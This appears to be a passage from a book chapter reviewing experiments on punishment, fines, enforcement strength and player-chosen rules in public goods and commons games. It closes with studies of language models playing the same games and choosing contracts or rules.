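The students played ten periods of this game and ten of a version in which they saw what each member had given and could then pay to assign punishment points to one another. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for the period by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. If all the students cared only about money, nobody would pay to punish in the last period, just as the village guard looks away when he gains nothing by collecting the fine. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period in turn, so the option to punish should not change how much they give.

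Some students kept the same three partners throughout, while others joined a new random group in every period. The table shows how many of their 20 tokens they gave on average.

| | No punishment, all periods | Punishment, all periods | No punishment, last period | Punishment, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same partners** | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| **New partners each period** | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

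In the groups that stayed together, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. At that rate, a lone free rider would keep about 14 of his 44 tokens, less than half of the 32 he would earn by giving everything. When the periods with punishment came second, students gave more in the first of them, before anyone had punished.

Students also punished in the last period, and in extra sessions where no two people met more than once, so they could not have hoped to gain from the offender's better behaviour later. Fehr and Gächter think they punished out of anger. The researchers asked 33 other people to imagine giving 16 while their partners gave 14, 18 and 2, and to rate their anger at the partner who gave 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.7, but it fell to 3.8 when the others had given little too. Fehr and Gächter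 (2002) later called such behaviour altruistic punishment.

These results contradict the prediction for selfish players, but they don't refute the practice of holding rules fixed. Luce and Raiffa would reply that the payoffs should have included the players' anger. The results do support Hurwicz's claim that some people will accept a loss to see others keep the rules, so a chain of guards can end with them.

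The last period also supports the view that expectations matter. With no future to consider, students with old partners and students with new ones were playing the same game, yet those with old partners gave 18.2 tokens and those with new ones gave 12.3. The rules and the money at stake can't explain the gap, but students with old partners had spent nine periods learning what to expect of one another.

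### What punishment costs

Punishment destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the person punished. In the first period, Fehr and Gächter's groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Groups with constant partners began to earn more with punishment in the fourth period and were about 20% ahead by the tenth. Groups with changing partners took nine periods to start earning more and finished about 10% ahead. Over time the threat of punishment became credible, so people gave more and had less need to punish.

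Later researchers disagreed about whether punishment leaves groups better off, partly because each team used its own version of the game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the cost of punishing and whether players could chat. They recruited 7,100 people online and tested 360 versions, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

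In the first wave of games, punishment raised average gifts from 73% to 80% of what players had, but it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody gives and 1 is what it earns if everybody gives everything. In a second wave, which had more groups per version, average earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could be due to chance, but only barely.

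In the second wave, the effect of punishment ranged from a 44% cut in earnings to a 29% increase, depending on the version of the game. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of the effect, followed by whether their money started in the common fund or in their own accounts. Features of the game also interacted. For instance, how much a longer game improved the effect of punishment depended on whether players could communicate.

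Alsobay and colleagues then built statistical models that predicted the results of new versions better than laypeople or experts did. This result supports Ostrom's warning against prescribing one remedy for every commons. It also suggests that a mechanism designer should test a penalty rather than rely on intuition, and measure what people earn as well as how much they cooperate.

### People who punish the generous

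In Fehr and Gächter's sessions, participants assigned a few punishment points to people who had given more than the average. Fehr and Gächter suggested reasons including mistakes, a wish to come out ahead of others, and revenge by free riders on the people they suspected of punishing them.

Punishing people who cooperate is common in some societies. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods games with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, sometimes so heavily that the option to punish no longer raised cooperation. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* names Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among the places where students quickly learned to profit from investing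 together. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many students paid to penalise people more generous than themselves, although they were profiting from that generosity.

The behaviour also occurs outside student groups. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports on two other games, played by 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. Some people in every population were willing to pay to punish, and several populations punished what the researchers called excessive generosity.

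Such results count against any theory that predicts behaviour from the written rules alone, since the same rules produced opposite effects. North's unwritten rules could account for the difference, as could Basu's expectations. For example, the game with two wardens had an equilibrium in which the wardens fined anyone who restrained himself.

Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was weak and people took a lax view of civic duties such as paying taxes. Courts had no role in these anonymous games, so any effect of the law must have come through habits people already had. But a comparison of 16 groups can't show whether weak law encourages such habits or results from them.

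### The day-care fine

A penalty can also increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four, and some parents came late, so a teacher had to stay behind. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. They removed it at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

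| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where there was a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that parents learned from the fine the worst that would happen if they came late. The contract had not specified what would happen to latecomers, so before the fine, parents who came late too often risked some unknown but perhaps serious response.

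Suppose a father values the extra time at 15 shekels. He guesses that each time he is late, there is a 1% chance that the centre will expel his child, which would cost him 3,000 shekels. Being late then costs him 30 shekels on average, so he comes on time. If the fine convinces him that the centre will never do more than charge him 10 shekels, he comes late. When the centre drops the fine, being late costs him nothing, so he has even less reason to come on time.

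The paper's title suggests another explanation. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher, and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time. A large enough fine could work under either explanation, and the weekly counts can't distinguish between them.

Rubinstein doubted the study, and in a passage quoted on Econlib he cited it as an example of behavioural economists accepting intuitive and "sexy" results too readily. He objected mostly to its methods, according to Truth on the Market's *Rubinstein on Behavioral Economics* (2007). Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, responded by repeating the work with changes he had suggested. The managers agreed that Rubinstein could telephone them, and the researchers recorded each family's lateness separately. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the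 fine ended. It increased most among families who had often been late before.

Later online survey experiments suggest the opposite. People who read about a day-care centre with a fine said they would be late less often, and their answers returned to the starting level once the fine was removed. These hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than parents' behaviour at real centres, but the evidence from real centres comes from one team, with six fined centres in each study.

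If the Haifa result holds, it counts against the traditional approach, because the fine did more than add a cost. It fits the example of the court whose orders gave drivers information. It also shows the danger of a regulator setting a small fine where people had feared something worse.

### Weak, middling and strong enforcement

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, asked whether better enforcement always improves behaviour. In their game, the first player decides whether to enter a contract with the second. If she stays out, each player gets 50 cents. If she enters and he keeps the contract, each gets $1.50. If he breaks it, a court holds him liable with probability *p*. If the court holds him liable, she gets $1.50 and he gets $1.20. If it does not, she gets 20 cents and he gets $2.50.

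| Chance of enforcement | He earns by keeping it | He earns by breaking it | She earns if he breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | $1.50 | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| **0.5** | $1.50 | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| **0.9** | $1.50 | $1.33 | $1.37 |

When the probability that a contract is enforced is 0.9, even a selfish second player keeps it. At 0.5 he breaks it, but the first player still does better by entering the contract than by staying out with 50 cents, so she has no reason to care whom she deals with. Dishonest people then earn more than honest ones, and Bohnet and colleagues expect dishonesty to spread. At 0.1 she enters only if she trusts him. If she can tell who is honest, honest people get the contracts, so honesty spreads.

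They tested this with 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard, who played nine rounds. The chance of enforcement was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 in the first three rounds, depending on the session, and always 0.1 in the last six. In the first three rounds of the sessions where players changed partners, second players kept 51% of contracts at 0.1, 32% at 0.5 and 86% at 0.9. Second players were therefore least honest at 0.5, but fewer deals succeeded at 0.1 because first players were much less willing to enter contracts. Players made and kept 26% of all possible contracts at 0.1, 30% at 0.5 and 86% at 0.9.

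Once every session was playing at 0.1, the share of contracts kept rose from 41% in the fourth round to 77% in the ninth. Bohnet and colleagues also found that, allowing for other influences, second players were more likely to perform if their group had spent longer under weak enforcement. In the last six rounds at Berkeley, players who had started at 0.1 kept 82% of contracts and those who had started at 0.5 kept 32%. At Harvard, however, the figures were 65% and 88%, the opposite of what the theory predicts. With so few sessions, it is plausible but not established that honesty grows under weak law.

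More recent evidence suggests that trust can depend on strong enforcement. In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) set up small markets in which seven employers made offers to ten workers over 15 periods. Each employer promised a wage and asked for a level of effort, but workers could always choose their own effort. First, employers saw real results from an earlier session. Some saw that workers had repaid high wages with high effort and others saw that they had not, so the two groups began with different levels of trust.

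| Enforcement | What employers could do | Effect of higher initial trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | promise any wage and pay less | none |
| **Medium** | make a binding wage promise | gains that faded |
| **Strong** | also recognise workers and recall their results | large, lasting gains |

Under weak enforcement, employers broke their promises and workers stopped believing them. Binding promises led some workers to repay high wages, but too few to make high wages profitable on average, and employers gradually learned this. When employers could also recognise good workers, they could reserve high wages for them. Trusting employers tried this and profited, but distrustful ones offered low wages from the start, so they never found out that it would have worked.

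Bartling and colleagues conclude that stronger enforcement creates additional equilibria and that trust helps select among them. Of the two main accounts of law, the traditional one explains why binding promises and records were necessary, and the one based on expectations explains why they weren't sufficient. In a fourth setting, where employers could see every worker's record, enforcement was strong enough to substitute for trust.

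### Rules with no penalty behind them

A penalty changes both payoffs and expectations, so experimenters can isolate the effect of expectations by using an announcement that leaves payoffs unchanged. In 2005, the legal scholars Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler tested announcements in a game like the land game, where both players lose if neither gives way. A message from outside the game highlighted one of the two peaceful outcomes. Players tended to follow it, even when they could see that a random device had chosen the message. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect only when that person had earned the role on merit.

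This result supports Basu's theory that law can work as a focal point. Nobody enforced the message, and the player instructed to give way would have preferred the other outcome. But yielding was his best choice if he expected his opponent to claim. In a later experiment on a property dispute, McAdams and Nadler found that a legal rule influenced people only when they had some need to coordinate. That also fits the theory, since an announcement can't select among equilibria when there is only one.

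Many people follow rules even when they have nothing to coordinate. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports four series of online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants. In the basic version, between 55% and 70% obeyed an arbitrary rule that cost them something, although they were anonymous. According to a summary in the journal column *Pandora's box*, they did so mainly out of respect for rules and because of their beliefs about what others do or approve of.

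More than half of these participants evidently cared about more than physical results, contrary to Mailath and colleagues' assumption. This favours Hodgson's and Searle's explanations, which rely on habit and duty. The sums in online experiments are small, however, and a herder who would obey a rule that cost him a few pence might not obey one that cost him his profit.

Respect for a rule may also fade when others ignore it. In 2008, the economists Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova added a stated minimum contribution to a public goods game, backed by incentives too weak to make giving profitable. With incentives held constant, a higher minimum led people to give more. Raising the minimum partway through the game revived giving for a while, but obligations alone did not sustain it.

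Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, offer a reason for the usual decline in contributions. Many people want to give almost as much as others do, but slightly less. Suppose that everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous period. A group that starts at 10 tokens gives about 1.3 in the tenth period. If an official minimum persuades the group to start at 16, it gives about 2.1 in the tenth. The minimum raises the starting point, but contributions still fall by 20% each period, so the group needs something more to keep giving, such as punishment by other members.

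### An authority that punishes the punishers

Real authorities usually act on people who already reward and punish one another. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models this with a prisoner's dilemma on a grid of 10,000 simulated players, each of whom plays against four neighbours. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

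Some players always cooperate and some always defect. Punishers cooperate and also pay to hurt neighbours who defect, while rewarders cooperate and pay to help neighbours who cooperate. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. An outside institution can add 1 to or subtract 1 from the payoff of any type it chooses in each interaction.

When a punisher gave up 0.6 to lower a defector's payoff by only 0.4 or 1, cooperation died out whatever the institution did. When the punishment lowered it by 3, the institution's choices mattered. The thresholds discussed earlier for the herders' game explain why. A defector gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator, so a neighbour's punishment has to exceed 2 to make cooperating with that neighbour the better choice.

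| The institution's policy | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| **Penalise defectors** | the only penalty that raises it |
| **Penalise punishers** | falls almost to zero |
| **Reward punishers** | rises substantially |
| **Reward plain cooperators** | little or no gain |

Plain cooperators benefit from punishment but give up no payoff to provide it, so they earn more than punishers and tend to replace them. Rewarding punishers offsets that disadvantage, while rewarding plain cooperators makes it worse. Even the best penalty only slowed the decline in cooperation, leaving less than a third of the initial level. Nguyen and colleagues also find that peer punishment is best for cooperation, whereas peer reward is better for total payoffs, because punishment lowers both sides' payoffs and directly benefits neither. This matches the gap between gifts and earnings in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments.

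The simulation formalises Ostrom's account of the nationalised forests. A government that treats villagers' own penalties as vigilantism and suppresses them can leave a village with less order than if it had done nothing. However, the simulation is not evidence about people, and it leaves out the village guard's problem because its institution always acts and has no payoff of its own.

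## Experiments in which the players choose the rules

In most of the experiments described so far, the researcher decided who could punish whom, and the players decided only how to act. Ostrom's objection to outside control was that people in a dilemma can often change the rules themselves. Experimenters can test this by offering players a choice of rules and seeing which they adopt. They can also test whether a rule works better because the players chose it, since villagers may obey a fine more readily if they set it themselves than if a ministry imposes it.

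### Talk and penalties in a laboratory commons

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared agreements without penalties, penalties without agreements, and the two together as ways to address a commons dilemma. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes the game. In each round, eight players divided their tokens between a safe market and a shared resource whose return fell as the group used it more. A token in the safe market earned 5 cents. If the group put *X* tokens into the resource, each token there earned 23 − *X*/4 cents.

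When the players put in a total of *X* tokens, the group gained *X*(18 − *X*/4) cents more than it would have earned in the safe market. This gain is greatest, at 324 cents, when *X* is 36. But a player who adds a token bears only a small part of the fall in everyone's return, so in equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens. The total is then 64, and the group gains 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

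When players could not talk, those with 10 tokens each earned 37% of the maximum, close to the equilibrium, and those with 25 tokens each earned −3%, slightly less than if they had left the resource alone. In another version, players talked face to face before every round after the tenth, then returned to their terminals and chose in private. Groups with 10 tokens each earned nearly 100% of the maximum and broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. Groups with 25 tokens each earned 62% and broke agreements 13% of the time. Standard theory predicts that talking would change nothing, because the players' promises were not binding.

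The difference may be partly because a cheat with more tokens does more damage. Suppose the group has agreed on 36 tokens, or 4.5 each. A player with 10 tokens who puts them all in lowers the others' gain per token by 15%. A player with 25 tokens does best to put in about 20, which lowers it by 44%. The players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had cheated. They could still scold the cheat, who often went back to the agreed level.

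In some sessions players could also pay to fine one another, and they did. When they couldn't talk, the fines and the cost of imposing them used up what the group gained from better behaviour. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt their own penalties earned close to the maximum possible, even after paying for enforcement.

These results support Ostrom's claim that people can write useful rules, but they also suggest that much of the improvement came from letting players talk. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a later experiment with a public good whose benefits and costs were nonlinear, unlike those in the usual games. Penalties between players did not increase cooperation, whether or not the players could talk. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better. This fits the finding of Alsobay and colleagues that communication was the best predictor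 of whether punishment would help.

### Moving to a group that punishes

People can also choose a rule by joining a group that already has it. In an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006, 84 people played the public goods game in groups of twelve. At the start of each of 30 rounds, every player chose one of two communities. Players in both communities decided how much of 20 tokens to give to a common project, and the experimenters multiplied the gifts by 1.6 and shared them equally among that community's members. Each player then received another 20 tokens, which members of one community could spend on rewarding or penalizing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a penalty took away 3.

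From the second round on, players saw the average gifts and earnings in both communities before choosing again. The table gives the original results as reported by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

| | With penalties, first round | Without, first round | With penalties, last round | Without, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
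| **Share of players** | 37% | 63% | 93% | 7% |
| **Average gift** | 13.0 | 7.2 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| **Average earnings** | 39.2 | 44.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |

At first, members of the community with penalties spent tokens on punishing and lost tokens to punishment, so they earned less than members of the other community. After about five rounds they earned more, and by the last round they earned almost the maximum of 52.

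A large community can share the cost of deterrence. Suppose eleven members give everything and one gives nothing. He keeps 20 tokens and loses about 2.7 from the project, so he gains about 17. Six penalty tokens cancel that gain, or about half a token from each of the other members. In the experiment, about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories. They had set three conditions in advance for the last round: a large majority would choose the community with penalties, its members would give more, and they would earn more. Five laboratories met all three. In Oxford, only 64% of players ended up in the community with penalties. In Warsaw, 83% did, but they did not earn significantly more than the others. Players did not show the early reluctance seen in the original experiment,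 as between 53% and 69% chose penalties in the first round.

Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending the result to other cultures. The pandemic stopped sessions planned for New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi. A related experiment in Turkey supported the original findings, although students in Istanbul, among other places, had punished generous partners in earlier experiments.

People seem less willing to vote for penalties than to move to communities that have them. In experiments by Botelho and colleagues in 2005, and by Matthias Sutter, Stefan Haigner and Martin Kocher in 2010, most participants voted against letting group members punish one another. Voters have to judge a rule they may never have tried, and the result binds everybody, whereas someone moving between communities can look at last round's earnings and can leave again. In another voting experiment, players readily chose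 a central system of fines when it was free, but when it carried a modest charge they often preferred to punish one another, and did better that way.

### An institution that everybody has to join

Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) let players create their own enforcement body. Each player first said whether he wanted to take part. Those who did could then set up an institution to penalise any member who failed to contribute, but only if they all agreed. Players who stayed out could still contribute nothing.

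With Fehr and Gächter's payoffs, if three of the four players bind themselves to give everything, each of the three earns 24, compared with 20 if nobody gives, and the outsider earns 44. Selfish players would therefore accept an institution with three members, but nobody would want to join as the fourth. For the same reason, Barrett's environmental treaty ends up with only three signatories out of 190.

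Players in the experiment often formed institutions, and cooperation and earnings rose. But they were unwilling to form one when somebody would stay outside and benefit from it. Three players who refuse to form an institution without the fourth give up 4 tokens each. If the fourth player expects them to refuse, however, he expects to earn 20 tokens by staying out, instead of 44, and 32 by joining, so he joins. Standard theory leaves out this dislike of free riders, which can make the full institution stable.

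The result is encouraging for villages and partnerships, where one refusal can stop a project, but it transfers less easily to treaties. Three governments that can profit by cutting pollution among themselves may not insist that 187 others join first, and their voters might object if they did.

### Does choosing a rule make it work better?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of choosing the rules, because groups that adopt penalties may have more cooperative members, and the penalties themselves change payoffs. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) addressed the payoff problem by using fines too small to make giving worthwhile. With Fehr and Gächter's payoffs, for example, giving nothing saves a player 12 tokens, so a fine of 5 would not change a selfish player's choice.

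Tyran and Feld found that such a mild law did little when it was imposed on a group, but compliance was much better when the players had voted for it. A vote in favour led players to expect that others would cooperate, and people tended to obey if they expected many others to. In Basu's terms, the vote worked as a public announcement. But players who give more under a mild law they voted for may have been ready to give more anyway.

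A hypothetical example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose 60% of people would vote for a fine. Whether the fine is imposed or chosen, these supporters cooperate 80% of the time under it and opponents 40% of the time. If a researcher imposes the fine on every group, the cooperation rate is 64%. Groups that vote for the fine will contain more supporters, say 75%, and their cooperation rate is 70%. Choosing the rule seems to add six percentage points, but the whole difference comes from the larger share of supporters in those groups.

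Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) separated the two. Their players first played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. A computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The players learned whether the rule had come from the vote or from the computer.

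Since everybody had voted, the researchers could compare supporters who got the fine through the vote with supporters who got the same fine from the computer. In the invented example, both groups would cooperate 80% of the time. In the experiment, the fine had a greater effect on cooperation when the players had chosen it democratically, even after allowing for the differences between supporters and opponents.

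This is the best evidence in the section that a rule can work better when the players choose it, but it doesn't settle why. People may feel bound by a decision they took part in, as Hodgson's and Searle's emphasis on duty would suggest. They may also learn from the vote for the fine that many others in their group wanted it. Either way, the finding makes it more likely that the six-country monitoring trials underestimated the effect of monitoring in villages that choose it.

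Letting players choose the rules doesn't always change the outcome. *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* describes an experiment in which players could invest in turning a shared resource into private property, and half of them did. Outcomes did not differ significantly between sessions where players chose the rules and sessions where the experimenters imposed them. Perhaps feeling ownership of a rule matters most when the rule is easy to break, as when the penalty is a mild fine, and less when a fence leaves players little to decide.

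### Voting for the worse game

Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster (2018) gave players a choice between a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which cooperation was the better option for everyone. A majority voted against the second game, although it would have left them better off. It looked unattractive because the researchers had added direct costs to both actions, with the heavier cost on defection.

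In the herders' game, for example, the village might charge a herder 1 for restraint, perhaps as a record-keeping fee, and 3 for overgrazing.

| | B restrains | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9, 9 | −2, 8 |
| **A overgrazes** | 8, −2 | −3, −3 |

Restraint is now dominant, and each herder earns 9, up from 0. But every payoff in the table is lower than in the original game. A herder who assumes that his partner will keep overgrazing expects his own income to fall from 0 to −2, so he votes no.

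A player has reason to vote for the charges even if he foresees only part of their effect. Let *r* be his estimate of the chance that his partner restrains without the charges, and *q* his estimate with them. Without the charges, he does best to overgraze and expects to earn 11*r*. With them, he does best to restrain and expects to earn 11*q* − 2. He expects to gain from the charges if *q* − *r* is above 2/11, or about 18 percentage points. The true change is from 0 to 100%, so he would vote no only if he seriously underestimated how much others will adjust.

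Players can make the same mistake in the other direction. Once the charges are in force, abolishing them would raise every number in the table, but both herders would go back to earning nothing. Players in the experiment supported changes of this kind too. The researchers measured what voters expected others to do and showed that mistaken expectations caused the bad votes.

This finding is more troubling for Ostrom than a group's failure to agree, because here the group could adopt a good rule without having to negotiate, and it turns the rule down. Shepsle's problem, that people can't choose rationally among institutions until they know the equilibrium under each, is therefore empirical as well as logical. The long-lived commons Ostrom studied may have escaped it through experience, which people voting once on an untried rule don't have. The fishers of Alanya spent more than a decade trying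 out ways to share the water, and Gürerk's players could compare two communities round after round.

### Language models in the same games

Researchers have begun to run these experiments with language models. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used Gürerk's design and payoffs with seven agents and 15 rounds. Four of the models they tested were conventional, and the rest were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

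| Model | Reasoning model? | Average gift out of 20 | Chose the community with penalties | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | no | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | no | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | no | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | no | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | yes | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | yes | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
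| **o3-mini, low effort** | yes | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| **o1-preview** | yes | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| **o1-mini** | yes | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The reasoning models gave less, and o1-mini's gifts eventually fell to nothing. It wrote that giving nothing maximised its own payoff where no one could enforce cooperation. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the community with penalties but still gave only about half its tokens.

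Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare these results with those from human players. Llama's average gift was close to the 18.3 tokens that people gave, but people used 1.66 penalty tokens for every reward token, while every model used fewer penalties than rewards. A reward moves a token from one player to another, but a penalty destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. This loss may explain why GPT-4o earned more than Llama, 48.1 tokens a round against 46.8, although it gave less. Without penalties, Llama would have earned about 51 tokens a round from the same gifts.

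The evidence is limited for some models, since o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each played only one game, while the others played five. We can also learn little about people from the results, because a model has nothing to spend its game tokens on and may have read about the experiment.

Later work suggests that the divide between reasoning and conventional models was temporary. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each played four dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, against every combination of the others. Without a device to support cooperation, all the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The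 instructions may explain part of the difference from the 2025 results, because *CoopEval* told each model to maximise its own points and the earlier experiment gave no goal.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of device: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round. Under reputation, players met new partners and could see what those partners had done before. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% means that everybody defects and 100% that everybody cooperates. The last column gives average payoffs after the models that earned more had become more common in the population.

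| Device | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, including partners' partners** | 23% | not measured |
| **Reputation, partner's own record only** | 32% | not measured |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these devices can support full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, except the simpler form of reputation, which can support it only in a Nash equilibrium. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each device. The differences in the table therefore come from which equilibrium the models reached and from mistakes, not from whether full cooperation was possible in equilibrium.

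In the mediator and contract parts of the experiment, the players chose the rules. Each player drafted a proposal and voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the most popular one became available. Players could still refuse to sign the contract or to hand their decision to the mediator. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and sometimes better. The models did less well in the trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return. The success rate there was 83% for Claude and between 50% and 67% for the other models.

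One good draft was usually enough, because the players tended to recognise it and vote for it. The players did not always gain equally. Under contracts, Claude averaged 56% and Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%. Gemini earned more than it could have from cooperation alone because contracts let players transfer payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

These agents chose rules better than the voters who rejected the better game, but their task was easier. The researchers had already picked the device, explained it, guaranteed its enforcement and told the agents to pursue points. The experiment is closer to a test of contract theory on the selfish, calculating players the theory assumes than to a prediction of what a village would do.

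*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote themselves with rules found by a computer search. Groups of six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, played a public goods game, a trading game and a resource-gathering game on a grid. In some runs, the agents could propose amendments every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. In others, they received fixed rules from the search, which had repeatedly changed the rules, simulated the game and kept the versions that scored best. The score combined the group's output, the survival of its members and the absence of conflict, with a ceiling of about 0.6.

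The searched rules scored higher than the agents' own rules in the public goods game (0.472 to 0.376) and on the grid (0.458 to 0.319). In trading, where the best move depended on private information about each partner, neither method did better than having no rules.

The search produced three short instructions for the public goods game: give all 10 tokens every round, spend 1 token punishing a player who gave less, and announce that you will give 10. In 30 runs with voting across the three games, no group proposed that its members pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the difference in scores to this, and suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to authorise penalties against their own members.

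Their own records make that explanation doubtful, because they show no spending on punishment in any of the public goods runs in this comparison, including those with the searched rules. The threat of punishment may have been enough, but a simpler explanation is that the agents' instructions told them to give 10 tokens. The voting groups adopted penalties in 29 of the 30 runs, but wrote them as automatic deductions, which the simulation did not carry out. The comparison is therefore partly between agents who were told what to give and agents who faced fines that were never collected. In the laboratory commons, by contrast, some groups of people adopted penalties and then used them.

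The agents' own rules had one advantage. Niranjani and colleagues also lowered the multiplier on gifts to the common pool without changing the searched rules.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| **1.0** | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| **0.75** | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, every 10 tokens given to the pool come back as 7.5, so giving destroys value. The searched rules still told agents to give everything, and those rules went from best to worst. The voting agents knew the multiplier and could write rules to suit it. This resembles Ostrom's case for rules that fit local conditions, and her account of forest regulations drawn up far from the villages. But the search was not rerun at the lower multiplier, where it might have found better rules. Niranjani and colleagues suggest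 using a search to supply the first set of rules and letting the agents amend them.
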